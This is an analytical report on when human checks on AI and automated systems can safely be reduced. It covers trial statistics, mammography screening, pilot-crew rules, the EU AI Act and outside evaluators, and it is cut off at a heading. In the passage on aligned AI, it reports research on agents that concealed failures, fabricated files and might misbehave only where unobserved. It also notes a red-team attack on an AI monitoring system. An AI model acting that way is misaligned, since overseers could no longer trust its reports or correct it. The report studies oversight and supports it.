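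Suppose a system makes 100 errors during a trial and staff catch 80 of them. Only the other 20 cause harm in the trial, but an organisation that then withdraws the staff should expect 100 harmful errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by judging the system's answers before anyone corrects them. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, and no specialist re-read the images at the clinic. The system detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Because those figures measure the system's own work, they are a fair guide to how it would perform alone.

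This method works less well when a person steps in partway through, as safety drivers did in Waymo's tests, or stands by to help, as surplus workers did in Japan's care-home trials.

People in a trial also know that researchers are watching them, so they may check with unusual care for three months and relax afterwards. A trial can therefore overstate how well even a reduced check will work. After the trial, the supplier may change the software, or the organisation may start using it on different cases.

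Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose withdrawing supervision in stages. An AI agent would start by assisting people and end by working independently under rules that people set, and each reduction in human involvement would have to rest on "measurable improvements, not assumption". This is sensible, but results from one stage describe only that stage. If a person approved every action in the trial, the results do not show what happens when someone reviews only a sample of actions a week later. Passing a supervised trial is therefore a good reason to run another trial with less supervision.

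### How many clean cases are enough?

A trial with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask which values of p would leave at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result. The highest one satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

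p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a system that handles 300 cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 failures a year if it handles 100,000 cases a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

Nolla Health's acne service in Utah can leave its first stage after 100 patients. A clean record over those patients would rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent. If the record stayed clean for the 500 further patients allowed in the second stage, it would rule out rates above about 0.5 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot would need many more patients to show that.

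The rule also requires that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the limit rises to 3 / (n × d). If they notice half, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 2 per cent. If they notice only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the limit is about 7 per cent.

Repeated observations of the same thing add less information than the rule assumes. A bed sensor that works for 300 nights under the same ten residents has been tested on only ten people.

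Testers can sometimes establish a low limit on the failure rate sooner by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose a sensor detects all of 300 staged falls. It could still miss up to about 1 per cent of falls, but if a resident falls on only one night in 100, it would miss at most about one fall in 10,000 nights. The calculation holds only if real falls resemble the staged ones and someone knows how often residents fall.

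### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial in which radiologists found more breast cancers with AI also tested giving most mammograms one human reading instead of the usual two, with AI selecting which ones still got two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

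The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the AI group. For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before they turned the marks on. Mammograms that the software failed to process received the standard double reading.

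The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind them.

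| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

The women in the AI group were no worse off on any of these measures, although radiologists did far fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. At the unfavourable end of the interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about 32 more interval cancers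 per 100,000 women.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

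The trial supports replacing the second reader with this AI for most mammograms, in a similar programme with similarly experienced radiologists. It does not show that a second reader adds nothing alongside the AI, because no group had both AI and two readers for every mammogram. The AI's help may have more than made up for missing the cancers that second readers would have caught.

The study also does not support removing the last human reader. Gommers told ecancer that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists also read the same mammograms, so the trial was supervised and does not show how screening would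 go without them.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the AI's risk scores so that the radiologists would expect cancer more often in high-risk mammograms and less often in low-risk ones. This should reduce both false alarms and misses overall, but it may make a radiologist less likely to find a cancer in a mammogram that the AI scored as low risk. Only one radiologist reads those mammograms, so no second reader could catch the miss.

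Radiologists in the trial often overrode the AI. The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent. Detection also appeared to hold up over time. Screening found 20 per cent more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to working with the AI and learned to trust it.

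That is good evidence against rapid complacency, but the trial also gave radiologists regular practice without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so about half their sessions had no AI. A hospital that adopts the AI system for everyone would end that practice. Most of the 16 radiologists had years of experience with the older system. The trial could not show whether they would read as well after five years with AI, or how well radiologists who trained with it would read.

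The results may not transfer to other programmes, because the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one country's screening programme. An American radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) pointed out that US mammograms usually have a single reader, so there is no second reader to replace. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for continuous monitoring wherever hospitals adopt AI, because its effect may vary between programmes and over time.

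### When human review makes results worse

People who favour withdrawing a check can argue that it saves money, but they have a stronger argument when the check itself causes errors. A reviewer can catch a system's mistakes and can also overrule answers that were right. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

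e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 60 of them but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct answers. Those changes add 99 new errors, so the total rises from 100 to 139. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so review that once improved the results can begin to worsen them, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

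*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than the people, combining them lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where the people were better, combining them raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the people alone.

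One of the experiments they describe shows both patterns, using the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, letting people make the final decision added about 40 errors per 1,000 reviews. In a lie-detection study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants with advice from a model that was 90 per cent accurate were right only 76 per cent of the time. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, which Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, doctors with access to it 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent.

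Newer systems have not changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost entirely separate from the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone.

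These averages don't justify removing human oversight in general. They mostly come from tasks where errors are common and one mistake counts as much as another, whereas many organisations keep a human check to stop a few very damaging errors. A reviewer could lower average accuracy and still prevent the worst outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments don't show how working with AI affects people's skill in the long run.

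Results also depend on how people and AI share the work. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. Across 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, independent judgement was more accurate. When people disagreed with the AI's advice after seeing it, they too often rejected advice that was right. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining doctors and AI models outperformed doctors alone and models alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because doctors and models tend to make different errors.

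Human review can help even when the AI is better at the task than the reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded. They did worse than the AI on every requirement when they worked alone, but with its help they caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than the AI alone. Feedback may partly determine whether review helps. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found tentative signs that people and AI work better together when people learn whether their decisions were right.

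Breast screening in England shows that the same check can do both good and harm. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of two readers with AI in the records of about 45,600 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated some cases, mainly those where the first reader and the AI disagreed, by deciding together whether to recall the woman.

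The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. They also raised the share of healthy women who avoided a recall from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent, which spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable on the evidence the arbitrators had, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. Removing the arbitrators would have caught more cancers early but caused thousands more false alarms. Better explanations from the AI might help arbitrators catch more of these cancers while still preventing false alarms.

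Removing a check can also create work elsewhere. In the same study, using AI as the second reader halved the number of ordinary human readings but increased arbitrations by 53 per cent. In a larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ordinary readings fell by 46 per cent but arbitration readings rose by 60 per cent, so total reading time fell by only 32 per cent. A reader with AI found more cancers overall than two human readers, but missed 40 that the human pair found, 35 of them high-risk.

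### Is the check worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. An organisation should keep the check while:

c < e × d × H

Here c is the cost of checking one case, e is the system's error rate, d is the probability that a check catches an error, and H is the harm from one error. Suppose a check costs €20 and catches 60 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error costs €10,000. If the system is wrong once in 200 cases, the check prevents an average of €30 of harm per case and is worth keeping. If the system improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the check prevents only €6 of harm per case and is no longer worth keeping.

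*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version that allows for reviewers' own mistakes. If r is the chance that an answer is still wrong after review, the check is worth doing when:

c < (e − r) × H

This reduces to the simpler rule when reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the earlier example, review raised the error rate from 1 to 1.39 per cent, so e − r is negative and the check would not be worth having even if it were free. The calculation should favour review more when the reviewer's mistakes do less damage than the system's, as when an unnecessary recall is less serious than a missed cancer.

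The rule can favour dropping a check either because the system rarely makes errors or because reviewers often miss them. At one error in 200 cases, if the probability of detection falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the harm prevented falls from €30 to €15 per case. Under the rule, the organisation would then drop the €20 check, even though the system is no safer. If better training or a lighter workload could restore detection to 60 per cent for less than €10 per case, the organisation would do better to improve the check, which would then prevent €30 of harm for less than €30.

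Organisations also rarely know the error rate, and the rule of three shows how much evidence they would need. In the table, the cost stays at €20 and the detection probability at 60 per cent, while the harm varies.

| Harm per error | The check pays above this error rate | Clean cases needed to rule that rate out |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| €10,000 | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| €100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
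| €1,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |

A short trial can justify dropping a check on mistakes that cost little. For million-euro mistakes, even a flawless pilot of a few hundred cases is almost no help, and the organisation needs targeted tests or a much longer record. The last column also assumes that the trial finds every error.

Supervisors can usually check some of a system's work instead of all or none of it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts by another AI. It was told that looking up one item took 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine items took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were faulty (27 ÷ 600 minutes). The reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two when the fault rate was close to 4.5 per cent.

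It would have done better with a partial check. One lookup caught 32 per cent of faulty drafts, so it was worth doing once about 1.6 per cent of drafts were faulty. The other eight lookups were worth adding only above about 5.9 per cent. These percentages are rough because they come from a single AI model and 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort. Still, a partial check can be worth keeping after a full one is not. The Swedish trial likewise kept the second reader for the riskiest mammograms.

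### The value of being able to take over

The cost rule counts only errors that the check catches while the system is working normally. People who keep checking may also be able to take over when the system stops working, but the rule doesn't count that benefit.

If a system handles 10,000 cases a year and is wrong once in 1,000, the €20 check costs €200,000 a year and prevents €60,000 of harm, so dropping it appears to save €140,000. If a faulty update then made the system wrong in 10 per cent of cases for three months, and nobody could switch it off, it would make 250 errors. If people who had kept in practice caught 60 per cent of these errors and people out of practice caught 20 per cent, the difference would be 100 errors, or €1 million of harm.

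If b is the chance of such a breakdown in a given year, E is the number of errors it causes, and d₁ and d₀ are the detection probabilities with and without practice, the yearly value of staying in practice is:

b × E × (d₁ − d₀) × H

With these numbers, the value reaches €140,000 when b is 14 per cent, or about one breakdown every seven years. If breakdowns are more common than that, the check is worth keeping, even though it would be withdrawn under the simple rule. If they are much rarer, withdrawal still makes sense.

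Estimating b is difficult because a reliable system has few breakdowns to count. The accounting firm AccComp had seven trouble-free years with its software, but that record is compatible with a yearly chance of a breakdown as high as about 35 per cent. Checking every case may also be a poor way to stay in practice, especially if people mostly approve cases without looking closely. The €140,000 is therefore better understood as the most the organisation should pay for the ability to take over, whether through this check or something cheaper.

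A check can also reveal that the error rate has risen. In this example, reviewing a random 10 per cent of cases would cost €20,000 a year but would be slow to reveal an increase. If the error rate rose tenfold to 1 per cent, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors would find about one error every two months.

The organisation that pays for a check may not bear the harm when errors get through. If a company pays €20 for each check but only a tenth of the cost of each error, it will drop the check far too early from its customers' point of view. Any calculation used to justify dropping a check should count the harm to everyone affected.

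### Would better-aligned AI make review unnecessary?

An AI system is well aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The cost rule partly supports the argument that well-aligned systems need less human review. If better alignment makes harmful errors rare enough, checking each case will cost more than it saves, particularly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

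But alignment removes only some causes of error. An aligned system can still renew the wrong prescription because the patient forgot to mention a symptom. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents will sometimes fail however well developers build them, because their users' needs can conflict. They also argue that the case for abolishing oversight relies on future advances that nobody has demonstrated.

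Higher volume can also cancel out better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications it receives. If 1,000 applications with a 2 per cent error rate become 3,000 with a 1 per cent rate, harmful approvals rise from 20 to 30. This is a good reason to track total harm as well as the error rate. It does not show that people should review every application, since the extra volume also triples the work of reviewing them all.

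*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that accurate systems can be more expensive to verify, because people are more likely to miss rare errors. That is true, but it weakens the case for human review as much as it strengthens it. A check that finds few of the remaining errors prevents little harm, and the organisation might do more good by spending the money on automated tests or on making errors easier to reverse.

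A more serious problem is that a badly aligned system might behave differently when it expects a check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or reporting results they could not support. They warn that an agent able to predict what people are unlikely to inspect could confine its bad behaviour to those areas. The rule of three would then be misleading, because it assumes that supervised cases resemble unsupervised ones. Even 30,000 clean supervised cases would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves without supervision. Better evidence would come from tasks where the agent cannot tell whether anyone will check, and where people later examine what it did instead of relying on its report.

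## Which oversight commitments have lasted once systems were trusted?

An organisation can usually drop a human check that it no longer finds worth the cost. It has less freedom to do so if a law, a regulator or an agreement with outsiders commits it to keep people checking. These commitments differ in who can end them, whether the system's good performance is a ground for ending them, who bears the cost, and whether anyone tests that they work. One hypothesis is that they last when outsiders control them and good performance is not a ground for ending them.

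However, an oversight commitment can last without working. A law can keep requiring a reviewer for years after the reviewer has stopped catching errors.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The success of cockpit automation has put this rule under pressure. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined a proposal from aircraft manufacturers for "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCOs), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The manufacturers argued that cockpits already had enough automation for this. The change could let long-haul flights carry fewer pilots and might eventually lead to single-pilot operations (SiPOs).

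The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flights on which one pilot works alone for part of the time would be as safe as flights with two pilots at work. In the version studied, one pilot could be alone for about two and a half hours. The researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry, ran two simulator experiments and worked through emergencies such as engine failures and fuel leaks.

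| What a second pilot does | Possible substitute | Problem with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, or visits from cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacity, and visits may come too late |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Aircraft systems, or pilots checking themselves | Systems can check only some predictable tasks, and people miss their own mistakes |
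| Takes over immediately | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |

An earlier simulation found that pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity. Cabin crew who looked in every 15 minutes and never missed the signs would still take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a pilot who fell ill at a random moment. In one of the new simulator experiments, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

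Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", not that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing. One simulator experiment with few participants also found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after a solo period. The result depended on the manufacturers having to show that one pilot was as safe as two, rather than EASA having to show that one pilot was less safe.

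EASA paused its research on single-pilot operations in June 2025, four years after it began, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The agency has not ruled out a change. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what it wants in cockpits before it reconsiders, including systems that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as saying that a change to allow flights with only one pilot is "not foreseeable in the next decade".

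Airlines pay for the second pilot, so EASA saves nothing by giving up the rule requiring two. Pilots' unions also defend the rule, out of concern for both safety and jobs. Pressure to end it may return, however. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from letting one pilot fly alone during cruise under the present limits on pilots' working hours, but thought there might be a benefit if regulators relaxed those limits.

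When two pilots are in the cockpit, they are not always both checking. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit, seen a colleague do so or flown while impaired by fatigue. Existing guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover. The second pilot still catches errors, as the diversion case shows, but requiring two pilots offers less protection than requiring two alert pilots would.

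### Article 14 before it applies

The EU's AI Act gives human oversight strong legal backing, but its main oversight duty has no track record because it does not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

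Legislators explained that the delay happened because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce it. Good performance by AI systems had nothing to do with the delay.

Article 14's oversight requirement applies however good a system's record is. But a provider that puts a system on the market before the deadline can go on selling the same model without meeting the requirement, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment program in 2029 that is exempt because the supplier first sold that model in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many suppliers update their AI often enough to lose the exemption, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

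The amendments also allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for products where other EU safety laws give equal or better protection, and they soften a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 does not mention deskilling, although the European Parliament had warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

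Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent it. The duty to raise awareness falls on the provider, which controls the screen design and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this organisation should share the duty, because Article 26 separately requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a court might disagree.

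A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. One wrong decision does not establish automation bias, since a careful overseer can make mistakes too. Sometimes people also disagree about which decision was right. Suppose a provider says that a hiring system is fair if it selects women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. A system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men fails that test, at 75 per cent, but an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one person. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records for signs of inattention, such as decisions that took only a few seconds.

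The Act's closest equivalent to the two-pilot rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

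Where the requirement applies, its value depends on how independently the two people judge. If each would catch 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 51 per cent. If both trust the system in the same cases, the second person adds almost nothing, though the organisation could still comply with the rule.

### Can a required check make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that a weak oversight requirement can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

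Green begins with evidence that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. They defer to algorithms when they should not, and when they overrule them, they often make the result worse. Green concludes that requiring a human check gives the public a false sense of security about systems that governments ought to improve or abandon. The requirement also shifts blame for errors from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

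In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the program's score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to consult a score that must not affect the sentence.

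Blame shifted to officers after Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man whom a face-recognition system had matched incorrectly. The suppliers blamed the way officers had used the match, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

Utah defended its prescription pilot by saying that a doctor reviewed every decision. This fits Green's argument in one respect, because the human check helped to justify continuing with a disputed system. But the doctors did scrutinise the AI's recommendations, and they wanted more information in some cases where it had recommended renewal.

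Gaube and colleagues offer a partial reply. They accept that oversight can fail, but treat this as a reason to design it better. Green's definition of oversight covers only a person's judgement at the moment of a decision. Gaube and colleagues add people who look for patterns across many decisions, and compliance officers who can order changes to the system. For example, a radiologist might miss one faulty report, while a colleague who reviews a month of results might notice that the software has become less accurate.

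Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which Laux and Ruschemeier read to mean that a provider cannot comply just by telling overseers that automation bias exists. This would close Green's loophole if regulators enforced it, but they also explain why enforcement will be hard. They suggest that the Act may tolerate some human error in order to keep decisions with people. That is a coherent reason to want human oversight, but it offers little to people harmed by those errors.

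Results since Green's survey also show that some human checks work. The arbitrators in the English breast-screening study prevented thousands of unnecessary recalls, but they also overruled the AI on some women with cancer. Green treats the possible benefit of better-designed oversight as an open empirical question. Asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's answer is one method that has improved results.

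Green's evidence about human limitations is stronger than the evidence that oversight rules make governments adopt bad systems. The second claim rests on individual cases, not on a comparison of governments that had such rules with similar ones that did not. Wisconsin's court, for example, might have allowed COMPAS even without such a rule.

As an alternative, Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, as manufacturers do under EASA. But approval before adoption would not by itself show whether overseers later became complacent.

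### Auditors and evaluators from outside

Repeated checks by outsiders could reveal such a decline. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of what they catch or whether the state will keep them. The annual requirement is a useful safeguard because developers must be audited again even after a good result.

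Some AI companies have voluntarily accepted outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its publications.

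OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases a model in the meantime.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The post appeared in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised METR access and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that Anthropic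 can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator in the same way.

The terms announced in October answer only part of this criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and this pledge might make withdrawal more embarrassing. But a company could replace an evaluator that published unwelcome findings without breaking the pledge.

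METR's work so far shows that an outside evaluator can find errors even without the power to punish them. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR could correct the public claim only because it had seen private figures. It calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

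Another member of METR's staff directly tested a safeguard by spending three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of AI automating research. It published both its original and updated reviews, said it expected the company to revise the public account, and promised a further review if the revisions changed its opinion.

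Redactions make it harder for readers to judge such work. METR addressed this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the missing passages contradict the findings.

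These agreements are too new to show whether they will last. Anthropic's embedded access is less than two months old, and METR's reviews of the company go back only to October 2025. At the 95 per cent confidence level used in the rule of three, a commitment that has survived one year could still have a yearly chance of ending as high as 95 per cent. The agreements will face a harder test when an evaluator publishes something that could delay a profitable model.

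### Do outsiders make commitments last?

For comparison, Anthropic was itself committed to approval prompts in Claude Code and has since stopped using them by default on most plans.

| Commitment | Who can end it | Can good performance end it? | Who bears the cost? | Does anyone test that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in airliners | European authorities | Yes, if one pilot proves as safe as two | Airlines | Yes, in simulators |
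| Article 14 | EU legislators | No, though lower risk can justify lighter oversight | AI providers, and organisations that supply the overseers | Not yet in force |
| Illinois audits | State legislators | No, the audits are annual | Developers, at least in staff time | Not yet in force |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic or METR | Nothing prevents it | Both, in staff time | Partly, through published findings |
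| Approval prompts in Claude Code | Anthropic or the user | Yes | Users, in time and interruptions | Yes, and people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |

The prompts fit the hypothesis, since the company could end them and did when its automated classifier performed better. The two-pilot rule fits only half of it, because outsiders control the rule but good performance could still end it. The rule has lasted partly because EASA requires proof that a replacement would work as well in emergencies, when a second pilot matters most.

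Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without one, and manufacturers went on to build two-pilot airliners. Outside control of crew requirements did not keep the flight engineer in the cockpit once officials accepted the evidence. That was not necessarily a failure, because an oversight commitment should end when the check no longer adds enough safety.

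Japan's night-staffing rules show why the standard of proof matters. The government controlled the staffing minimum there too, but lowered it largely on evidence about how much working time sensors saved. EASA, by contrast, asked what would happen if the only pilot awake fell ill. If the Japanese ministry had required similar evidence about how emergencies at night would be handled, it might have kept more of the human check.

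Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a counterexample to the hypothesis that oversight commitments last when outsiders control them and good performance cannot cancel them. It meets both conditions, yet legislators postponed it before it had applied to any system. The duty has not been repealed and may still prove durable. But a commitment can weaken because the authorities are not ready to enforce it, even if nobody has come to trust the technology.

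Some checks have lasted even though organisations could drop them by performing well. Japan's private care homes can apply to work with fewer staff if their results are good enough, but very few have done so. Many did not want to, and others found the tests too demanding. A commitment can therefore last because the people who run the organisation still value it, or because giving it up is difficult.

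The hypothesis is better supported as a claim about speed. Anthropic made the alternative to its approval prompts the default within five months of releasing it as a preview, whereas EASA spent four years on its proposal and kept the two-pilot rule. EASA's slower process also left a public record of the reasons, which outsiders could challenge. Even so, the two-pilot rule is the only one of these commitments to have lasted through decades of reliable automation. It may have survived as much because plane crashes are highly public and pilots have strong unions as because of EASA's standard of proof.

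## How can a rarely needed human check be kept working?

A rule can require a human check without keeping the checker alert or skilled. Several practices aim to keep checkers alert and skilled, but the evidence for them is uneven. For years, airports have inserted fake threats into images of real baggage, and researchers have compared the results with those of tests that use real prohibited items. Researchers have studied two other practices mostly in laboratories and online: training checkers on system failures, and having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer.

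### Planted errors

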